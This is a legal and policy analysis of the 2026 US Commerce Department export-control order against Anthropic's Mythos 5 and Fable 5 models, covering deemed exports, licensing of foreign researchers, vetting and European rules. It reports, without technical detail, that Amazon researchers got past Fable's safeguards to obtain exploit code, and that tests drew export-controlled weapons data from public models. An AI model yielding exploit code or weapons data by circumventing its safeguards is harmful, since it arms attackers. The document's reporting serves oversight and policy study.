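Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use, on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

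On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to apply for a licence, until further notice, before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying it.

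Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

In the letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but did not give the evidence for it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said publicly that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which he said made a cyber weapon operable. According to this account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's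 "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust.

Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

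Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so a standard requiring perfection would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

If Anthropic was right about the other models, restricting Fable alone would have done little to keep these abilities from a foreign intelligence agency. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But the government could reply that Fable was a version of Mythos, a model with much greater hacking ability, and that a narrow bypass might lead to a wider one. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually.

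The claim that Anthropic refused to cooperate is harder to judge. Reuters' source said the government first contacted the company on the Friday it sent the letter. If so, Anthropic had at most a few hours to assess the report before the order arrived.

Anthropic technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Commerce would no longer require a licence to release Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, even for Anthropic's staff.

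A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane. Fable became available again on 1 July.

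Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce had reassessed the risk that the models would be diverted. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

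### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick's first letter relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act. It did not rely on 4E091, the control list entry for model weights, which was unenforced and did not restrict online use.

The main weakness of the first ground is the breadth of the order. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person in the world. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the citation odd for this reason, and adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some public basis for finding a risk, but it knows of no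 precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for all foreign persons.

Commerce could defend part of this breadth. The section covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales, and access to an online model is easy to divert. A Chinese agency could have opened an account through a front company in Portugal, and Anthropic would have had trouble noticing, so a ban covering only users in China and Russia might have failed. This argument is weaker for Anthropic's own employees, since the company knew who they were.

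Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what the factual basis for the finding was, which agencies or contractors had tested the models, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities. The last question matters because public open-weight models are outside the EAR, so Commerce could not have used section 744.22 against them even if they were just as dangerous.

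### The emerging-technology ground

Section 4817 of the US Code codifies section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which sets out the procedure for controlling emerging technologies. It allows Commerce to impose interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, so an is-informed letter is the right kind of instrument. But these controls are for technologies that officials have identified through the Act's procedure, which requires consultation between agencies and public comment.

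The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it didn't have to. Commerce might cite its 2018 notice on emerging technologies, which included AI, but asking for comments on a broad field is very different from identifying two particular models. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited by Dawn, so no past practice settles the question.

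Mayer Brown also doubts that an AI model counts as "technology", because Lutnick did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, before AI models of this kind existed. The objection is more serious for section 4817, which covers only technology, than for section 744.22, which covers any item subject to the EAR. A model file stored in the United States is surely an item, even if it is only software.

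Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was less sceptical, and called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before its text was public. Rozenshtein thought that export control law could support some order about these models, but that whether it supported this one depended on what the government was trying to control: the weights, the models' answers, or any use of the models.

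### Receiving a model and using one

Model weights fit the export rules easily. If Anthropic emailed the weights of Mythos 5 to a customer in Germany, that would plainly be an export. If a foreign engineer in California examined them, that would probably be a release of technology, as both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay accept. Source code is an even clearer case, because the deemed export rule explicitly covers it.

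Whether the deemed export rule covers weights is still somewhat arguable. The rule excludes object code, and weights, like object code, are meant to be read by machines rather than people. BIS classed weights as technology in 4E091, but it has since removed that entry.

Most of Fable's users never receive its weights, so an order limited to weights would not have affected them. To stop those users, Commerce had to treat access to the running model as an export.

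BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, where it treated remote access to cloud software as not being an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, but companies would normally expect it to withdraw the old guidance first.

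Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs copy its models' abilities this way. If a rival with access to a model can reproduce much of it, then giving access might be equivalent to releasing the technology behind the model.

The Harvard Law Review essay rejects this argument by comparing it with the treatment of object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but giving a foreign person object code in the United States is still not a deemed export. Likewise, access to a model should not count as a release just because a user could laboriously copy the model. The comparison works for a foreign user in Chicago but is weaker for a user in Paris, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For the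 user in Paris, the better argument is that Anthropic sends only the answers abroad, not the model.

Rozenshtein thinks that some of a model's answers might themselves be exports, since the EAR's definition of technology is broad enough to include instructions for building a listed hacking tool. If Fable wrote such instructions for a user in Paris, Anthropic would have sent technology to France. But most answers contain no such instructions, and Lutnick's order named the models without mentioning particular answers. The government would have to justify a complete ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

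Another difficulty with this theory is that BIS has said potential access is not a release, and answers a model has not yet written are only potentially available. The theory would support an order about certain categories of answer much better than one about every answer.

### The bill on remote access

Congress was already considering whether to give BIS the power that Lutnick's order assumed it had. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate "remote access" to items subject to its jurisdiction, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The definition in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person who uses an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. With that determination, it would cover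 a foreign person in Paris using a model on a server in Virginia.

The bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover remote access. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, said the law did not "explicitly" cover it. If they were right, Commerce's order to Anthropic relied on a power that the House had voted to create five months earlier.

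The debate is good evidence of what members of Congress believed in 2026, but weaker evidence of what the 2018 Act means, because one chamber of a later Congress can't settle what an earlier statute means by passing a bill. Legislators also sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about whether an agency has it. The speakers were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips, not of people who ask a chatbot questions.

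One supporter told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its definition applies to any foreign person. The bill would give a future order like Lutnick's a much firmer legal basis.

BIS's November 2026 rule on renting chips is more consistent with the old opinions than with the Anthropic order. BIS created what Morrison Foerster calls an end-use control on the chips themselves, rather than declaring that a data centre exports computing power whenever a Chinese customer logs in. The rule therefore doesn't depend on treating remote access as an export, though BIS hasn't necessarily given up its claim over hosted models.

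### What has happened since June

No court appears to have ruled on the Anthropic order. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the US in Washington on 23 June. It makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, and it said that losing Fable caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on the protection of informational materials.

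Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, but Commerce withdrew it a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to stop. They sometimes make an exception when the government remains free to repeat what it did, and Legion could point to Lutnick's statement that he might bring the requirement back. But the company would still have to show a real prospect of losing access again.

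The members of Congress had asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic. It's unclear whether Commerce replied. In the published parts of its later letters to Anthropic, the department explained why it thought the risk had fallen but didn't defend its legal authority.

The remote access bill has also made little progress. It went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

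Administration officials have continued to defend using export controls on AI companies. When the order ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back the model (Stan, 2026).

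Remarks like these might help a company that challenged a future letter. Section 744.22 requires an unacceptable risk involving foreign military intelligence, and a company's refusal to cooperate is not such a risk. The government would have to argue that the refusal mattered because it left a dangerous weakness in place. By Michael's account, that is roughly what happened in June, but the argument would be harder to make against a company that had only declined a voluntary review.

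The threat of a letter may be enough to influence companies. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for government review of advanced models before release, and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening, though it may have had other reasons to agree.

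### A letter about a secret training method

Lutnick's order covered the Mythos and Fable models but did not mention the methods used to develop them. Under its wording, an Anthropic engineer could apparently still explain an unpublished training technique to a foreign colleague who was no longer allowed to use Fable. But section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology, so it does not limit BIS to finished models.

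Suppose BIS sent the San Francisco company a letter requiring a licence to release its training method to any foreign person. The company could not use Anthropic's best legal argument, which is that a Fable user receives answers and never sees the model, because the Indian researcher receives the method itself when she opens the training document. That is a release under the ordinary rules, so BIS could treat it as an export to India without the remote access bill.

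BIS would also avoid having to describe the secret techniques, which it would have to do in a control list entry. It could refer to "unpublished technology for the development of" a named model and leave the company to work out which documents this covered.

BIS would still have to find a military-intelligence risk, which would be harder than it was for Fable. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and Amazon had demonstrated a specific weakness. A document on a company's internal network is much less exposed. BIS might need evidence that a foreign agency was trying to recruit the company's staff, or that someone had already copied similar files. If BIS relied on section 4817 instead, it would face the same objection that it was skipping the Act's procedure.

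Secrecy matters much more once BIS can send a letter, because section 744.22 gives BIS no power over information outside the EAR. Without a letter, the company has little reason to care whether the document is EAR99 or outside the EAR, since the researcher can read it either way. If the company had published the method, or if the method came from a project that qualified as fundamental research, the letter would not affect whether she could read it. If the company had published only part of the method, the letter could apply to the rest.

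The company could respond to the letter by posting the method online, because the rule on published information lets it publish without a licence. The foreign agencies that worried BIS could then read the method too. Few companies would give away a valuable secret to avoid a licence application, and if one did, BIS might write another exception to the rule, as it did for files used to make firearms.

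## What a licence requirement would mean for foreign-national researchers

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for the San Francisco company's training method, the company could still employ its Indian researcher, because the EAR don't regulate hiring, according to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*. The requirement would apply to what she learns at work. Her employer would have to identify which parts of her job involve learning the method and keep her away from them until BIS approved an application in her name.

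### A week in the lab

Suppose the requirement covers the method and also the code and weights of the new model it produced, and she has no licence yet.

The training system's source code is released to a foreign-national researcher when she opens a file and reads it, whether or not she copies anything. Having permission to open the code is not a release if she never uses it, because potential access reveals nothing. A glance at a colleague's screen probably isn't a release either. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that seeing an item briefly doesn't necessarily release the technology needed to make it. She could also run the finished program without reading its source code, since the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code.

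A foreign-national researcher might run a job that loads a model's weights onto a server and tests them. She sees only the scores, so it is hard to say what the company has revealed to her. She would learn almost nothing from reading the billions of numbers in the weights file, but with a copy she could run the model herself. Whether weights count as technology for this purpose is still arguable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines a deemed export as "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology. If weights do count, the government could argue that giving her a copy is a transfer even if she never looks at it, so a cautious company would treat the download as the export.

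If an engineer explains the method aloud at Wednesday's design meeting, the company releases it to every foreign person who hears and can follow the explanation. Inviting someone to the meeting is not a release. When the Indian researcher explains an idea of her own to an American colleague, there is no export, because the listener isn't a foreign person. If a Chinese colleague is also listening, there is a deemed export to China, even though the speaker is foreign herself. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* calls this a "deemed re-export", but the regulations use that term for releases outside the United States.

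A foreign-national researcher might get a link to a shared dashboard of results. If the page contains technology, such as a chart of how each change in the training data affected the model, the company releases that technology to her when she views it. The company's logs will record that she opened the page, but not which charts she read.

Suppose someone posts a line in a 60-member chat channel saying when to lower the learning rate, which controls how fast the model changes during training. Even a single line can count as technology under the export rules if people need it to develop the model. The company then makes a deemed export to the country of each foreign member in the United States who reads it, so one message might count as exports to a dozen countries.

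Encryption only partly avoids the licence requirement. Sending or storing technology isn't an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from sender to recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. No third party may have the means to decrypt it, so a chat service whose operator can read the messages doesn't qualify. The technology also counts as exported once a foreign recipient opens the message.

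For example, a foreign-national researcher might ask her company's unreleased model to fix a bug and learn nothing about its weights or design from the answer. Whether the company has released anything to her depends on what the answer contains. If the model can search internal documents and explains a secret method to her, the effect is the same as if she had read the documents. She may be responsible as well as the company, because the rule on releases also covers causing a release "to yourself". An order that treated any use of the model as an export, as Commerce's order to Anthropic did, would cover her question about the bug whatever the answer contained.

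The licence requirement depends on what a foreign researcher received, but a company mostly controls what she can open. It can't see what she has understood from a page. If it leaves a controlled method on a network that all staff can search, it may later have to show that none of its foreign researchers found it. Most companies would rather restrict the folder, so people lose access to much more than the law requires.

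### One team under three rules

In a hypothetical team of five, everyone wants to read the same document. One is an Indian-born permanent resident of the United States. The other four, who hold temporary work visas, are a Canadian citizen, an Indian citizen, a Chinese citizen, and a Canadian citizen who was born in China and used to be a Chinese citizen.

If the document contains EAR99 know-how, such as an ordinary training method, all five can read it without a licence, provided none of them has ties to a restricted organisation. BIS considered the case of an Indian who joins an American company's training programme while on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List. The company needs a licence to discuss its proprietary technology with him, even if that technology isn't controlled for India, because he still works for the listed organisation and BIS treats a release to him as a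 release to his employer. If he had left the organisation, the company could hire him and would need a licence only for technology on the control list that requires one for India. An AI lab that hosts a visiting researcher from a listed Chinese university should therefore ask whether the researcher has resigned or is only on leave.

Now suppose the company designs its own chips, and the document describes a component whose technology requires a licence for every country except Canada. The permanent resident and the Canadian can read it. The Indian and Chinese citizens can't, unless an exception applies. The Chinese-born Canadian can, because his most recent citizenship is Canadian. The Bureau of Industry and Security once used almost exactly this case as an example and said it would recognise such a person as Canadian.

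Under a worldwide order like the one Anthropic received, only the permanent resident could read the document without a licence.

| Team member | EAR99 know-how | Listed technology (all countries except Canada) | Worldwide order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US permanent resident | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Canadian citizen | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Indian citizen | No licence | Licence, unless an exception applies | Licence |
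| Chinese citizen | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The exceptions in the third column mostly help nationals of partner countries. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, explains that they let companies release certain controlled technology to these people without applying for a licence. India has qualified for one of the broader exceptions, Strategic Trade Authorization, since 2018, though that exception doesn't cover every entry and has its own paperwork. According to the article, no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals. The ENC exception for encryption technology is a partial counterexample, because it covers Chinese staff. Whether any exception would survive a worldwide order would depend on the order's terms.

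The EAR treat a Chinese citizen and a Chinese-born Canadian citizen differently because one of them changed citizenship, even if they have the same education and the same relatives in Shanghai. In unusual cases where a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of possible involvement with a missile programme, BIS examines family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country's rules to apply.

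If the document contained technical data about a weapon, releasing it to the Chinese-born Canadian would be an export to China as well as to Canada, because the ITAR also count past citizenships. The State Department has a policy of refusing licences for exports of such data to China.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced computing and chipmaking technology to China in October 2022, but excluded certain deemed exports from the licence requirement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, American companies could therefore release some of this technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence, even though they would have needed one to send it to China.

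The Commerce Department's inspectors warned in *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023) that the exclusion could pose a significant risk of releasing technology to China's military. A year later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases to China. The inspectors were mainly concerned about releases that didn't require an application. In the same audit, they reviewed 76 of 17,801 approved applications for exports to China and found that none of those approvals broke the rules.

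### Applying for one person at a time

The company has to consider export controls before the researcher starts work. When it petitions for an H-1B visa, a common work visa for specialists, it must certify either that it needs no licence to release technology to her or that it will get one before giving her access. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) warns employers not to treat this certification as routine. Each violation of the export rules can lead to a civil penalty of about $374,000 or more, and to 20 years in prison if it is wilful.

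Upadhyay also suggests that releasing "certain AI model training parameters" may require a licence. That warning was stronger in February 2026, when the regulations still contained the unenforced entry for model weights. For an ordinary training method, the company can normally certify that it needs no licence. If an order imposed a licence requirement a year later, the company could not have known about it when it signed the certification.

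The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains what an application must contain in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). Each application can cover only one foreign person, and BIS returns any that lists more. The company sends copies of the researcher's passport, visa and work authorisation, along with a letter of explanation, a résumé and its technology control plan. The company must also state the value of the export on the form, and can enter one dollar.

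A licence application requires a more detailed résumé than a job application does. It must include the researcher's place of birth, every citizenship and foreign permanent residency, all her employers and their addresses, her publications, and any military service, even if it was compulsory. The company has to explain any gaps in her education or employment. BIS uses this information to judge whether she might pass the technology to someone else.

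The letter supporting a licence application may be harder for an AI lab to write than for a chip company. It must identify the technology by its control number, define its limits, and explain precisely what the researcher will do with it. BIS says that "for research purposes" is too vague. A chip company can usually say which component an engineer will design. A researcher looking for better ways to train a model may not know which methods she will need in three months, so the lab has to choose between a narrow description that soon stops covering her work and a broad one that BIS may not accept.

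BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The standard conditions are fairly light. The company reports once a year whether the researcher's job or immigration status has changed. She certifies in writing that she understands the licence and won't pass on the technology without first getting any authorisation she needs. The company must also have procedures to ensure she stays within the licence's terms. The licence lasts only while her visa and work authorisation are valid. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs the licence and the reports stop.

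The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add other conditions, and its standard ones used to be stricter. Its older *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* limited each licence to two years and to the minimum technology needed for the job. For licences on chip technology, the guidelines also barred access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for neural networks. Conditions like these would matter a great deal to an AI researcher, who may need to know how a colleague's part of the training run works to improve her own.

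While she waits for a decision, the company has to keep her off the controlled work. She can do almost anything else, including reading published papers, working on a project whose results are outside the EAR, and using any know-how that the requirement doesn't cover. She can tell her American colleagues everything she knows about the method, but they can't tell her what they have found since the requirement took effect. She might have to leave a meeting before the team discusses the new results. If the requirement covered a model her whole team used every day, there might be little useful work left for her.

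### How long applications take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS calls this expeditious because the statutory benchmark is 90 days, and notes that a government shutdown lasted 43 days that year. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023, which critics use as their comparison, and 60 days in 2024, which BIS uses. Most of the slowdown therefore happened before the present administration took office.

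The average may understate the wait, because it leaves out applications that are still pending. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a trade association. About two thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that BIS has held routine applications indefinitely, and says that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff.

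The process can also take longer for ordinary reasons. BIS may refer an application to other departments, which have 30 days to give a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee and sometimes then to a more senior one, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The deadlines pause while the company answers a request for more information. Few applications reach a committee. In fiscal 2023, the first committee reviewed 614 cases and the second 45, out of nearly 38,000.

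None of these figures is specific to deemed exports. BIS used to publish separate analyses of deemed-export applications, which its *Licensing Analysis* page lists alongside its general statistics up to 2019. The licensing figures in its 2025 report don't separate out deemed exports. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* notes that BIS's figures on licence decisions for China from 2018 to 2022 exclude them. So there is no good recent figure for how often BIS refuses a licence for a foreign employee.

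The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 85% of all licence applications in fiscal 2023, returned 13% without a decision and denied 2%, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. For applications involving China, the government approved 69.9% in fiscal 2022 and took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all applications, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Most of the China applications were for exports to China, and a researcher who lives in California and works for an American employer may pose less risk. But BIS now says it has ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" of licences, so approval rates in 2026 may be lower than in 2022 and 2023.

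The best recent evidence on deemed exports themselves is Zheng's survey, but it is limited. Of the 20 companies that answered the relevant question, seven (35%) complained of delays in deemed-export licences. Companies also described rejections they thought unjustified, trouble recruiting foreign nationals, and projects they couldn't staff. Companies with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, and none of the percentages is specific to AI labs.

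Under a worldwide order, a lab with 400 foreign researchers would need to file 400 licence applications on the same day, more than 1% of what BIS handles in a year. Even at the official average, the researchers would wait 62 days. Commerce withdrew the whole Anthropic order after 18 days, so Anthropic's staff would probably have waited longer for licences than they did for the negotiations to succeed.

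### How many researchers this could affect

AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff, and the usual figures don't measure nationality. Just Security reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Many of those people are not foreign persons under the EAR, so an order on deemed exports would not affect them. The 70% includes, for example, an engineer born in Delhi who became an American citizen and an American who took a degree in Toronto.

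All five members of the team are foreign-born, but only four are foreign persons. Two of those four need a licence or an exception for the listed technology, and none needs a licence for the EAR99 method.

A second set of figures comes from MacroPolo, a research group that tracks where AI researchers study and work. According to Khawam and Schnabel, it found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. They also say that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That seems high, since it would leave only 28% for China and all other countries combined, and it would be unwise to rely on it without knowing which researchers MacroPolo counted.

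These figures are based on education, so they too include people who have since become Americans. They also cover people who publish at conferences, while the researchers most affected by a rule on secret methods may publish very little. Foreign nationals probably do a large share of the work at American AI labs, and many of them are probably Chinese, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact number.

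### When the model supplies the controlled information

A lab can restrict a folder because it knows what is in it, but information that a model generates only when someone asks for it is much harder to restrict. Tests by the Law Reform Institute suggest that this is already a practical problem.

Khawam and Schnabel describe the tests in their earlier article for Just Security. The institute worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under the ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards. They then assessed whether the answers would probably count as technical data controlled by the ITAR. Every model produced such information in at least one category.

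The tests were a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong. The institute hasn't said which categories it tested, to avoid guiding people who want the information. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking the result. The classification also rests on expert judgement, and the State Department might disagree with it. Still, the finding that plain questions were enough is hard to dismiss, and models have improved since.

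The risk is greater inside a lab. An internal model may be more capable than the public version and may not yet have its safeguards, and some employees' job is to ask it dangerous questions. If a Chinese citizen on the team tests whether a new model can help design a missile part, and the model succeeds, she has received technical data and the company may have exported it to China without a licence. Khawam and Schnabel think it is most defensible to treat the company that built the model and granted access as the exporter. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so the company could be liable even if it hadn't expected the answer.

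The company can't easily avoid this by checking each answer first. An expert may need hours to decide whether a passage falls under the ITAR, the EAR or neither, and the result also depends on who is reading it. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping some employees away from work designed to draw out weapons information, rather than from the model itself. For Chinese nationals this may be the only option, since the State Department's policy is to refuse them licences. Some risk would remain, because a model can give controlled information in response to an innocent engineering question.

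### Control plans and graded vetting

Companies and universities that handle controlled technology usually manage these problems with a technology control plan, as they have for decades. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and regular self-evaluation. The San Francisco company's plan might include a list of projects that involve controlled technology, a locked room for the chip designers, separate permissions for each part of the code, and a short course on what not to post in the chat channel. A company applying for a deemed-export licence has to submit its plan.

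An ordinary plan logs who opened which file. Khawam and Schnabel argue that AI labs should also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs would discourage misuse, help the company find violations, and give it records if it decided to report one. They would also put a lot of sensitive material in one place, including any controlled outputs, so the company would have to restrict access to them.

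The main part of their proposal is stricter screening for employees with more dangerous access, as is done for government jobs.

- Most employees would have only their immigration status checked and their names compared with the restricted lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who run tests on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The term comes from the ITAR and covers regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.
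- The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

Khawam and Schnabel want a person's contacts and conduct to decide the outcome, not nationality alone. This would be fairer than a ban, and it fits how diversion happens, since someone has to pass the information on. But contacts and nationality are hard to separate. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week and flies home each New Year has both continuing contact and regular travel, as do most other Chinese researchers abroad. Unless reviewers treat family ties leniently, the review may sort people largely by nationality.

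The middle group could also be much larger than the proposal implies. Khawam and Schnabel say that most employees would need only the lightest check, but a large share of the technical staff at a leading lab may use unreleased models. If everyone who queries one needs a contacts review, that would become the normal check for researchers.

State law can also make vetting harder. Most of the leading labs are in California, where an employer that uses an outside investigator to screen staff must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns. Khawam and Schnabel propose that the government do the sensitive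 part of the vetting and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a few defined jobs. Either change would make vetting easier for companies, but a researcher might lose access to her work without learning why, which would make a mistake hard to correct.

Vetting doesn't replace a licence. Even if the Chinese citizen on the team passes the strictest vetting, the company has to apply for a licence before showing her the listed chip technology, although the vetting may help persuade BIS to approve it. A worldwide order would cover both her and the Canadian, however carefully the company had vetted them. For EAR99 know-how that no order covers, the law doesn't require a plan or vetting, and a company that adopts them does so to protect its secrets or prepare for a change in the rules.

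### The idea of barring foreign staff

Some administration officials apparently floated going further than licences and barring foreign employees at American labs from using frontier models. Khawam and Schnabel attribute this to a June 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site. Industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order on AI. The same report described wide concern in the industry, after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, about a crackdown on foreign AI talent.

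The account of the proposal relies on unnamed officials. It doesn't establish how senior they were, whether anyone drafted a text, or whether the bar would have covered green-card holders. The executive order doesn't mention the bar, which is consistent with the account but would also be expected if nobody had proposed one.

The administration's published policy at the time suggested that it did not intend to keep all foreign staff away from the most advanced AI models. About a week before the Anthropic letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure these models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Vetting foreign staff would be largely unnecessary if the government intended to deny all of them access.

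## How Europe and China treat unpublished research

In the United States, research can stay outside the export rules if the researchers are free to publish the results and intend to. The EU and Britain instead exempt research that is far from any practical use, even if it is secret. In October 2026, China proposed adding the know-how for training large AI models to its control list by name, which the United States has not done. The proposal exempts whatever is already public.

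### The European exemptions

The EU and Britain take most of their control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The United States and Russia are members, but China is not. The arrangement doesn't bind anyone directly, so each country writes the lists into its own law. The EU does this in Annex I of its 2021 dual-use regulation, and Britain uses an updated version of the list it inherited from the EU.

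Both lists repeat a general note from the Wassenaar text. Under this note, controls on technology don't apply to information "in the public domain", to "basic scientific research", or to the minimum information needed for a patent application.

Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This definition is close to the US rule on published information, including in how it treats copyright, and much wider than the ITAR's definition of the same phrase.

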